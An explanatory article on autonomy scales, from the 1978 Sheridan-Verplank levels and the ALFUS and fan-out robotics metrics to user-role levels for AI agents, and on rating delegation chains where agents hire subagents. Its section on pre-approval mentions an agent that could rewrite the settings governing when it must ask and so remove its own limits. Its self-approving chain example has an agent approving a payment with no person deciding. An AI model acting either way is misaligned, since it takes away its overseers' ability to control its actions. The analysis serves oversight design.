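# Rating the autonomy of AI agents that delegate to other agents and services

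## Autonomy scales and chains of delegation

An autonomy scale is a set of grades for how far a system acts without the involvement of whoever set it to work. The best-known one dates from 1978 and came out of research on undersea robots. Engineers later wrote one for driving automation, and researchers have written several for AI agents, meaning programs built around a language model that use software tools to pursue a task.

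Most of these scales describe one person and one machine. An AI agent may now start other agents, call an agent that belongs to another company and pay for services, so a single human decision can set off a series of actions by systems the person has never dealt with. This raises the questions of what grade the series should get and at which points a person actually approves anything. Knowing what the grades were originally for helps answer both.

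### Why people grade autonomy

Designers of automated systems used to give each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a dynamic control task, argues for intermediate levels because they keep the operator involved. An operator who still does part of the work understands the situation better than one who only watches, and is better able to take over.

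Some of the evidence comes from aviation. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, recounts that as early as 1987 Wiener had said that manual work brings heavy workload and fatigue, while full automation brings boredom, complacency and loss of skill. Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared five levels of automation, from none to full, and found that performance was best under manual control and worst under full automation.

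An overseer can also use an agent's autonomy grade to decide how much control to demand. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that an organisation builds for itself, calls for more rigorous governance at higher autonomy levels. It takes its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user, from operator to observer. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can require a highly capable agent to ask before every step or let a mediocre one run unsupervised.

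### The ten levels of 1978

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Human divers were reaching their limits, and no robot could do the work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed that the machine make some of the decisions and a human operator make the rest.

Their original table ran to three pages. The version people usually cite is a condensed list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000 and that Gawron reproduces. In plain words it runs like this:

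| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or leaving it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Saying yes, without which nothing happens |
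| 6 | Gives the person limited time to object, then acts | A veto, until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Remembering to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer advises and the person chooses what to do. From level 5 up, the computer carries out the action, and between levels 5 and 7 the power to approve it passes from the person to the computer.

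At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects within a set time. If the operator has stepped away from the console, a mechanical arm at level 5 waits, and only time is lost. At level 6 the arm moves when the time runs out, although nobody has decided that it should. A log entry reading "no objection" looks the same whether the operator considered the action or was away.

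The length of time the human has to veto an action therefore matters a good deal, and the popular condensed list differs from its source on this point. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 table, where the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list changes this to "a restricted time to veto", which is close to the opposite. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that level 6 includes no stop command, though its description depends on one.

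At level 7, people can no longer prevent the action and can, at best, repair its effects. How much that matters depends on the action. If a hotel lets guests cancel free of charge for two days, a reservation made at level 7 is similar to one made at level 6 with a two-day window, provided somebody reads the report. A non-refundable payment made at level 7 cannot be recovered.

The same levels appear in current advice to people who build agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three tiers. For irreversible or expensive actions, the agent waits until the user approves, rejects or changes the proposal, which is level 5. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and a short time to cancel, such as thirty seconds, which is level 6. For actions such as web searches, the agent proceeds and logs the action. This is closer to level 8 than to level 7, because users see the action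 only if they open the log.

### One operator, one machine, one step

Sheridan and Verplank restricted their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". The table had one column for the human's functions and one for the computer's, with arrows between them. Only the human could request options, and only the computer could "tell", meaning report what it had done. Johnson and colleagues infer from this an unstated assumption that the person starts the activity and has a duty to monitor it. Later researchers extended the levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

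The restriction to one step matters because a grade depends on the size of the task. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The cars were "fully autonomous" over the course but far from it for a trip to the grocery store. Some that failed the course could still follow a road without traffic, so they were fully autonomous for that smaller task. Virtually any machine earns the top grade if the task is small enough. This is a problem for rating agents that delegate, since delegating consists largely of dividing tasks into smaller ones. An agent that only compares hotel prices can be at level 10 for that job without raising concern.

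Another criticism of the ten levels is that they use a single dimension. A caption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls them "mind-limiting", because on such a scale more automation always means less human control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. This is an improvement, but a rater still has to specify whose control counts in a chain of five parties.

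### From one task to a chain

Suppose a person asks a planning agent to arrange a team meeting for at most 4,000 euros. The planning agent starts a search subagent to look for venues and a booking subagent to make the reservation. The booking subagent deals with a hotel's agent. The hotel has no kitchen staff that day, so its agent hires a caterer's agent.

This is a delegation chain: a sequence in which a person gives a task to an agent, which gives part of it to another agent or service, and so on. Each handover, between the party that gives the task and the party that receives it, is a link. From the person to the caterer there are four:

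1. The person hands the meeting to the planning agent.
2. The planning agent hands the reservation to the booking subagent.
3. The booking subagent hands the event to the hotel's agent.
4. The hotel's agent hands the lunch to the caterer's agent.

The search subagent sits on a side branch, one link below the planning agent.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. Either end of a link may be a human or an AI. The paper argues that the literature has dealt mostly with humans delegating to AI. In the example, this covers only the first link, since the other three have an AI at both ends.

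The planning agent is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts within the same system and under the same operator. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this arrangement. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, describes each subagent as working in an isolated context with a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools, then returning its results to the main agent. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, the main agent receives only the result, without the reasoning that led to it.

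If the search subagent returns three hotels, the planning agent does not know about the thirty it dropped. Fetching options seems to rate only level 2 or 3 on the old scale, but Johnson and colleagues had already asked who really holds the power when the party that fetches the options can filter them and the receiver has no other way to know what they were. In this example the receiver is another AI, and the person is one step further removed.

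These links can also form without anyone planning them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, lists five agents that can start subagents. In one of them, the language model decides when to start a subagent, what task to assign it and when to collect the result.

The hotel's agent and the caterer's agent are external agents, meaning that other organisations run them and the caller cannot inspect how they work. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost and confidence to differ between a subagent whose capabilities the caller fully knows, an external agent that has earned trust, and one the caller has never worked with. They also describe recursive delegation, in which an agent's job is to find other agents and assign them work. The hotel's agent did something similar when it hired the caterer, and the person who wanted the meeting may never know.

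Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Today's models comply with any instruction that does not trigger a safety rule, so in a long chain of delegation a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents unquestioned. Suppose a person asks an agent to arrange lunch and mentions a colleague's nut allergy. Every agent in the chain has to pass that detail on. If the third one omits it, the caterer's agent receives an ordinary lunch order and has no reason to query it.

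### Where an approval can sit

An approval point is a place in a chain where an action waits for a decision. Pausing an agent for a human decision is common practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 5 academic papers, 15 production systems and 4 plug-ins with some mechanism for it. These mechanisms differ in what the person decides on.

In the simplest arrangement, the user approves or rejects each action, which is level 5 applied repeatedly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper on agents that run scientific workflows, describes a strict example in which submitting a workflow always requires the user's approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. A known problem with asking about everything is what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", where users start to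 click yes by reflex. Users can also approve actions one by one that together exceed the limit. Three bookings of 1,400 euros may each look reasonable, but they add up to 4,200, which is over it.

When a person reviews an agent's plan, one decision replaces many small ones. The coding agent Devin stops for approval of its plan, then stops again when it has a proposed code change ready. Approving a plan gives the person more control when the plan is more specific. A person who approves "book a hotel and lunch" leaves nearly all the specific choices to the agent.

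Pre-approval is permission given in advance, and it can cover a plan, a budget such as the 4,000 euros, or a class of actions. A class has to be defined carefully. In *PegasusAI Studio*, the agent may edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Such a write could change the settings that determine when it has to ask, which would let the agent remove its own limits. Many systems first block actions on a forbidden list, then allow those on a permitted list, and send the rest to a person. The permitted list may even grow without a deliberate decision. In one option in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the system learns from a user who always says yes and stops asking.

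The person can also wait for the result and then accept or reject it. This suits work that can stay in draft, such as code that takes effect only after somebody accepts it. It suits a hotel booking badly if the subagent has already paid by the time it reports back. The last option is to review receipts or logs afterwards. This is hardly approval, since no action is still waiting for a decision, and the reviewer can at most cancel, complain or tighten the rules for next time.

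Any of these can be in place and still fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, lists prompts that come too often, are too technical to follow, or arrive after the meaningful decision. The last can easily happen by accident in a chain. If the search subagent has already thrown out every hotel but one, a prompt to confirm that hotel gives the person little choice.

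### Approval by a person, approval by an AI

Suppose the booking subagent proposes a hotel and books it once the planning agent approves, without the person's knowledge. Between the two agents, this is level 5, because the subagent needed approval before booking. For the person, the system chose and booked a hotel on its own, which is level 7 if it reports the booking afterward and higher if it doesn't. Sheridan and Verplank did not need to specify who filled the human role, but in a chain of delegation, each rating needs to specify who does. Feng and colleagues allow the user in their scheme to be an AI, so ratings on their levels also need to specify who the user is.

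An AI approver can compare the running total with 4,000 euros at every purchase without getting tired, though ordinary code could do that more reliably. Its weakness is that it may not be independent of the agent it checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that copies of one model under different role names share training data, prompts and sources, and so tend to make the same mistakes. If the planning agent and the booking subagent both rely on the same misleading hotel page, the second opinion adds little.

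It also matters which person approves. If a manager at the hotel signs off on the caterer, a human has approved the fourth link, but the manager is looking after the hotel's interests rather than those of the team eating the lunch.

Here is where a person could step in, if the designers of the various systems allowed it:

| Moment | What a person could decide | Which person |
|---|---|---|
| The request to the planning agent | The ceiling of 4,000 euros and any other conditions | The one who asks for the meeting |
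| The plan, before any subagent starts | Date, town, how to divide the money | The same |
| The search subagent's results | Which hotel on the shortlist | The same |
| The booking subagent's commitment | Yes or no to this hotel at this price | The same |
| The hotel's agent hiring the caterer | Which caterer, at what cost | Someone at the hotel |
| The finished booking | Keep it or cancel it, if cancelling is still possible | The one who asks for the meeting |

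Someone who uses only the first row makes one decision and leaves every other choice in the chain to software or strangers. If they use every row open to them, they have more or less arranged the meeting themselves and might see little benefit from the agent.

Different links in a delegation chain can easily be at different levels of autonomy. Rating the whole chain at one level requires a rule for combining them, and a scale made for a single step has no such rule. For example, if a person approved the hotel for a meeting but never heard of the caterer's agent, the 1978 scale doesn't determine whether the meeting was arranged at level 5 or level 10.

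## Teams of unmanned vehicles: rating a mission from its parts

Engineers who build unmanned vehicles needed a rule for combining autonomy levels well before anyone built agents on language models. A reconnaissance mission may involve several aircraft and ground vehicles, each doing some things alone and others under remote control, and whoever commissions them wants to know how autonomous the team is as a whole. The US standards institute NIST began a series of workshops on the question in 2003, and people from more than 20 government organisations took part in the first. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) graded subsystems, single systems and "systems of systems" in separate tiers. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) described how to grade a mission by scoring its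 parts.

### Three axes

A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why they measure more than the absence of a person. ALFUS has three axes:

- **Human independence** covers how much the system does without a person. Its measures include the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that people wrote beforehand, and the operator's workload.
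- **Mission complexity** covers the number of subtasks and vehicles, the precision and collaboration they need, and how much planning happens on the way.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and the like. One proposed measure divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would work. In an empty field every direction will do, so the ratio is 1. If no move works, it is infinite.

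Only human independence corresponds to an autonomy level in the usual sense, and the other two give it context. The scale runs from 0 to 10, with descriptions for five of the scores:

| Human independence | What the person does | Share of mission time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steers by remote control | Up to all of it |
| 1 | Decides, and supplies waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
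| 7 | Sets strategic goals and receives information | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Close to zero |

The rows rest on the assumption that approving takes a lot of time, which is reasonable for someone watching a vehicle's camera but wrong for many AI agents. If an agent works for an hour and then asks its user to confirm a payment, the user may need only two seconds. The agent scores 4 if rated by the approval and 10 if rated by the user's time.

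### Scoring a mission

To score a mission, the evaluator chooses the relevant measures and their weights, splits the mission into subtasks, and splits those again until they are small enough to judge. The evaluator scores the smallest subtasks, averages their scores to get a score for the task above, and repeats this up to the whole mission. Huang and colleagues also allow scoring the larger tasks directly, and say that the choice between the two methods needs more study.

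The group's example is the reconnaissance of a route. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on one measure of complexity and 8 on another. The second measure has a weight of 1.2, so the group calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. Dividing by the number of measures means that a subtask with 10 on both would score 11 on a scale that stops at 10. The group had not settled whether weights should add up to a fixed number, and recommended using only weights of 0 and 1 for the time being.

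The arithmetic is easy to repair, but averaging has a worse problem. Suppose a team of vehicles has to clear a road of bombs, and an evaluator scores each subtask for human independence:

| Subtask | Score |
|---|---|
| Plan the route | 1 |
| Drive to the site | 3 |
| Scan the road | 4 |
| Send pictures to base | 2 |
| Blow up a suspected bomb | 10 |

The average is 20 / 5 = 4, the score for a mission in which a person approves decisions, even though the vehicle sets off the explosion without anyone's approval.

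Giving the explosion three times the weight of the other subtasks raises the ordinary weighted average to 40 / 7, or about 5.7. No finite weight will bring it to 10. The average also depends on how the evaluator divides the mission into subtasks. If the evaluator lists the drive as five separate legs, each scoring 3, the unweighted average falls to 32 / 9, or about 3.6, even though the vehicles do the same things.

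Huang and colleagues knew that an average is not always suitable. They give the example of a vehicle with sophisticated tactics and poor perception. Its lower score should count, because it can't use the tactics without seeing properly. That makes sense for judging a vehicle's capabilities. The highest independence score, which is 10 here, is more informative for finding out whether something happens without a person's consent. But it would also be 10 if the only automatic step were compressing the pictures, so a maximum is of little use without a record of which steps can do harm.

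ALFUS covers harm by including risk in its measures of mission complexity, but averaging each axis separately hides whether the risky subtasks are the supervised ones. For example, a mission might have two subtasks, blowing up a bomb (complexity 9) and sending pictures (complexity 1). One team has a person control the explosion (independence 1) and sends the pictures automatically (independence 9). Another does the reverse. Both teams average 5 on both axes, but the first is safer.

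Merging the axes into a single number discards even more information. Huang and colleagues thought such an index was probably an oversimplification. They asked how to interpret systems that score 5, 5 and 5, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6 on the three axes, since each set adds up to 15.

### Fan-out

A score for human independence describes how little a system needs its operator. Robotics researchers also measure this from the operator's side, as the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich treat fan-out as a measure of how far a robot extends a person's attention, which they consider a better goal than autonomy for its own sake.

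The calculation needs two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below some threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. For identical robots that work independently:

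Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run on its own for 270 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can serve nine others like it in the meantime, for a fan-out of ten robots. The operator is busy for the whole 300-second round. A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

A team of different robots needs a separate check. The team is feasible only if each robot can run unattended for as long as the operator needs to deal with the others. Suppose three robots each need 30 seconds of attention, and one of them can run unattended for only 50 seconds. The operator needs 60 seconds for the other two, so the team isn't feasible, even if those two could run unattended for an hour.

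Neglect time depends on how well the operator needs the robot to perform. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes while distracting them with other work. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a series of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had dropped to nearly zero. Someone content with 40% could therefore run more robots than someone who wants 80%. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to get into trouble. This raises fan-out without getting any more work done.

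### What happened when people tried it

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with races. Eight people at a time sat at identical workstations, each with 18 simulated robots and a maze containing ten hidden targets, and the fastest won money. The prizes mattered, since some participants in earlier trials had sat out the time and collected their pay. Olsen and Wood counted how many robots were active on average, for three kinds of robot:

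| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

One person could run more robots at once when the robots were cleverer or the mazes were easier, so a robot's fan-out depends partly on where it is working. When Olsen and Wood made the simplest robots move three times as fast, fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning people couldn't keep even one of them going all the time.

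Olsen and Wood had also tried to measure neglect time in advance, by putting a robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and waiting for it to get stuck. The results were consistently too high because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, often trusted the robots only with short trips, and sometimes watched a robot that was doing fine. Interaction time is also hard to measure, because it includes choosing which robot to attend to and remembering what that robot was doing. Both probably take longer as the number of robots grows, but the formula treats interaction time as constant.

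Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, examined another omission, the time a vehicle spends waiting for a person. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on missions to destroy air defences. Every participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four versions of the software:

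- The "manual" version listed the schedule as text.
- The "passive" version drew it as a timeline.
- The "active" version also marked busy periods and recommended changes.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Aircraft sometimes waited because the operator was busy with another one, but the operator's failure to notice that an aircraft needed something caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. In the example above, 60 seconds of waiting would reduce fan-out from ten to 270 / (30 + 60) + 1 = 4.

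Applied to the study's data from the harder sessions, the correction lowered the predicted number of aircraft by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was still 36% in the superactive version, where the operator had the least to do. People using the active version did surprisingly badly. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule that the software kept flagging, and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence, but operators' failure to notice was important in all four.

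### Approval costs capacity

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares nine experiments, eight with unmanned vehicles and one with air traffic controllers. The researchers graded the automation in each on a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Where the software helped with navigation but operators had to approve its decisions about the mission, one person could handle four or five vehicles. The number rose to 8 to 12 only in studies where the software could navigate or make mission decisions and the operator could at most veto what it did.

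These numbers are rough. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels afterwards to experiments designed for other purposes, and the highest figure comes from cruise missiles, which fly one way and leave little time for discussion. The trade-off is still plausible, and it is the main reason anyone would want to remove an approval point.

During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. In such conditions, a veto window offers little protection, even though a person formally has the final say.

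Requiring operators to approve proposals can also lead to mistakes. In one of the experiments, operators had grown used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and destroyed more things that weren't targets as a result.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues gave each experiment up to three grades, for keeping the vehicle moving stably, navigating, and managing the mission. All the experiments fully automated stable movement. With separate grades, a reader can see that software flies the aircraft while a person approves the targets, which an average would hide.

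### Commanding a leader

If one person can handle about four vehicles, adding a layer of control is one way to let that person handle more. In hierarchical control, the operator gives goals to a group leader, which may be software, and the leader directs the vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues propose a version in which the operator deals with a single mission manager and leaves routine navigation and steering to automation. One experiment they compared came close to this. In a simulation of up to eight loitering munitions, the vehicles coordinated to identify which was best placed to act, and the operator set only high-level goals.

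In theory, a person with four leaders, each directing four vehicles, has 16 vehicles while paying attention to only four things, and another layer makes it 64. But the formula now applies to the leaders, and a leader's neglect time depends on whether it detects when one of its vehicles is failing and how well it reports this. Cummings and Mitchell's participants overlooked aircraft that were on the screen in front of them, and an operator working through a leader may not see the individual vehicles at all.

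The ALFUS score is also ambiguous for vehicles in a hierarchy. A vehicle that takes every order from a software leader has no contact with a person, so it scores close to 10 for human independence, however tightly the leader controls it. If an evaluator counted the leader's orders as a person's orders, it would score close to 0. The booking subagent in the meeting example has the same problem.

### Supervising AI agents

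Programmers now run several coding agents at once, so they are a natural group in which to look for a fan-out limit. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for coordinating and monitoring such agents with 16 participants, most of whom had little experience doing this. With the tool they ran 3.25 agents in parallel on average, about one more than without it. They also expected that they could comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents in future, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool.

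The figure of 3.25 is close to the four or five vehicles in the older experiments, but the two measure different things. The 3.25 is the number of agents people chose to run, and a person can run an agent without supervising it well. Participants' sense of being in control rose only slightly, from 3.94 to 4.31. One of the two who didn't prefer the tool was "scared of giving up control" and reported "not thinking as hard", which is much like the concern about drone operators losing situation awareness.

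### When agents create agents

Under the fan-out formula, the person who wants the meeting is running one agent, well within anyone's capacity, although five are acting on the request. The formula assumes that the operator knows how many robots there are and has decided to run them. An agent that can start subagents changes that number itself, perhaps while the person is away.

The formula also requires the robots to be independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. They tested the formula on robots that weren't quite independent by having 24 people each manage three robots that could all collect the same targets. Their predictions were good in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted, because they posted robots in different areas and used whichever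 was nearest to a new target. The lack of independence helped here, but among agents it can easily do damage, as when one of them fails to pass on the nut allergy.

It is also hard to know when an agent needs help. Olsen and Wood could tell that a simulated robot needed attention because it stopped moving. A subagent that has misunderstood its task keeps working and returns a result that looks like any other, so the person has no sign that its neglect time has run out. Unlike a stranded robot, the subagent may also be spending money in the meantime.

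Rating a mission with ALFUS requires a list of its subtasks. Military planners can write that list beforehand, using standard tasks and an existing chain of command. An orchestrator may write its list only after it receives a request, and may write a different one the next time. An evaluator can score the finished job from its logs, but someone deciding in advance whether to let the agent run needs a score for the worst list the orchestrator's permissions would allow.

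Even then, the list includes nothing outside the organisation. The team that wants a meeting cannot score the caterer's agent. Leaving that agent out has the same effect on the average as giving it a weight of zero, which in ALFUS means that a task is not applicable.

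## Five levels based on the user's role, applied to a chain

The scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang is based only on the user's role, whereas an ALFUS score for human independence depends partly on how much time an operator spends on the mission. Feng and colleagues wrote their scale for agents built on language models and expected some of those agents to have other agents as users, so it is an obvious scale to try on a delegation chain.

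### The five roles

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent five times, changing only the user's role. The agent always has the same model and tools, and the user always asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | The user's role | How the research gets done | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
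| L2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan; the user might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent | Either can take over work from the other, and both can see the progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on something consequential | Approval prompts, with conditions the user can set |
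| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

The level numbers are easy to confuse with those on the 1978 list. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at L5 the agent acts without the user's approval. The role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside an older one by Morris and colleagues, who named their levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. Their scale puts the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3, the reverse of the order here. "Consultant level" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the user or the AI is the consultant.

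Real products rarely have a single level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) rated 30 products from public information, without testing them. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4, and the browser agent Comet from L4 to L5. HubSpot's tool for building business agents was at L1 to L3 while someone set up an agent, but the finished agent could run at L5 because a database change could start it with nobody present. The definition of a user is hard to apply in that case because it is unclear who made the request.

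### A level for each link

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks an agent with medical knowledge for information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent may ask the chatbot for clarification, but this doesn't make it the chatbot's user, because it didn't make the initial request.

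The example has two links, each with its own level. Suppose the person has high blood pressure and asks whether they can take ibuprofen. The chatbot passes the question on, and the medical agent asks which blood pressure medicine they take. An agent that leads the work and consults its user for information is at L3. The medical agent's user is the chatbot, so the second link is at L3. The chatbot might ask the person, search the earlier conversation or guess. The link is at L3 in all three cases, but the person learns of the medical agent's question only if the chatbot asks them.

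On the 1978 scale, the booking subagent that needed the planning agent's approval was at level 5 towards that agent and level 7 or higher towards the person. The user-role levels also give two ratings. The subagent is at L4 towards the planning agent, and if the person only watches the log, the chain is at L5 towards them, because they can switch everything off but have nothing to approve.

Under a strict reading of the definition, the person has no level towards the booking subagent, because they sent requests only to the planning agent. But Feng and colleagues also define an agent as a compound software system containing one or more AI models, so a rater can treat the planning agent and its subagents as one agent with the person as its user. This is reasonable when a single operator runs all three, but harder to justify for the hotel's agent, which works for somebody else.

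Other definitions of autonomy disagree about whether oversight by another AI makes an agent less autonomous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how independently an agent acts without human intervention, so a subagent that has to ask another AI for permission would still count as highly autonomous. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) counts the involvement of any other entity, human or AI, so the same subagent would count as closely supervised. Either definition is usable, but a rating under one doesn't show how the agent would rate under the other.

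### Testing the combination rules

A combination rule derives one autonomy level for a whole chain from the levels of its links. To test some candidates, here are four ways to set up the meeting example as far as the payment to the hotel:

- **Cautious:** The planning agent consults the person about hotels and gets a yes before paying. The search subagent goes through 300 pages of prices without any input.
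- **Hands-off:** The person makes the request and hears nothing more until the meeting is arranged. The subagents do exactly what the planning agent tells them, one step at a time.
- **Self-approving:** The person has asked to approve the invitations to the team. When the booking subagent asks for approval of a hotel, the planning agent decides.
- **Forwarding:** When the booking subagent asks for approval of a hotel, the planning agent passes the question to the person and waits for the answer.

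| | Cautious | Hands-off | Self-approving | Forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent towards the person | L3 | L5 | L4 | L4 |
| Search subagent towards the planning agent | L5 | L1 | L4 | L4 |
| Booking subagent towards the planning agent | L4 | L1 | L4 | L4 |
| Longest run of actions without a person's decision | 300 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Who decides on the payment | The person | The planning agent | The planning agent | The person |

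**A chain can be rated at the highest level of any member.** The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses this rule for its risk tiers. A multi-agent system gets the highest tier among its agents, because orchestration can spread the effects of a high-risk agent to the others. Any agent at L5 is in the top tier. The rule avoids the problem that averaging caused in the bomb-clearing mission. But it rates the cautious chain L5 because of a subagent that reads prices, and the self-approving chain only L4, although no person approves its payment.

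Rating a group by its highest-rated member can also understate what the group does. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system at ExxonMobil in which a supervising agent directs subagents that find gaps in drilling data, work out the cause and start repairs. They rated each subagent C3 on their five-step capability scale, but the whole system C4, because it could break a request to "find and fix data gaps" into steps by itself. They recommend that raters assess the system as a whole. Their scale measures capability, not autonomy, but the rule fails in the same way.

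Rating a chain at **the lowest level of any member** gives the hands-off chain L1, the bottom of the scale, because its subagents act only when the planning agent tells them to. A developer could bring any chain down to L1 by adding an L1 tool such as a spelling checker.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) models groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. It proves that if every AI in the group exceeds a certain autonomy threshold, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet four basic conditions, one of which is that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee. The minimum autonomy level is the right quantity for this theorem because it determines whether every AI is above the threshold, but it would still make a poor grade for the group.

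Using **the level of the link nearest the person** is the best of the simple rules. It ranks the cautious chain lowest and the hands-off chain highest, and the user on that link is certainly a person. But it gives both the self-approving and forwarding chains L4, though the person decides on the payment in only one of them. The chain's level also stays the same however many caterers the hotel's agent goes on to hire.

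A rater can measure the longest stretch without a person in actions or in time. Counting actions gives the cautious chain by far the worst rating, because looking up 300 prices counts for more than sending one payment. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it stops, but calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because subagents work in parallel, which shortens the time. Thirty agents working for ten minutes can do as much as one agent working for five hours. A designer could also shorten the measured time by having the agent ask every minute whether to continue, but most users would soon stop reading the question.

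**A list with one level per link** keeps the most information, and readers can recognize the hands-off chain by the L5 at its top. But it gives no way to rank L3, L5, L4 against L4, L4, L4. Orchestrators also produce branching trees, so the list can get long, and the entry for an external agent may have to stay blank. The biggest problem is that the self-approving and forwarding chains have identical lists.

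Those two chains rule out every possible combination rule, not only those on the list. Such a rule uses only the levels of the links, which are the same in both chains, so it must give both chains the same grade, even though a person decides whether to spend the money in one and an AI decides in the other.

The planning agent in the self-approving chain can be rated L4 because Feng and colleagues let the user set the conditions for approval, and this user named only the invitations. A defender of combination rules could reply that it isn't at L4, since an L4 agent asks before consequential actions and paying for a hotel is one. But if the rater has to find out what the subagents are doing before grading the first link, that grade already describes the chain below it. Either way, the rater needs to know whether the question about the payment reached a person, which the separate levels leave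 out.

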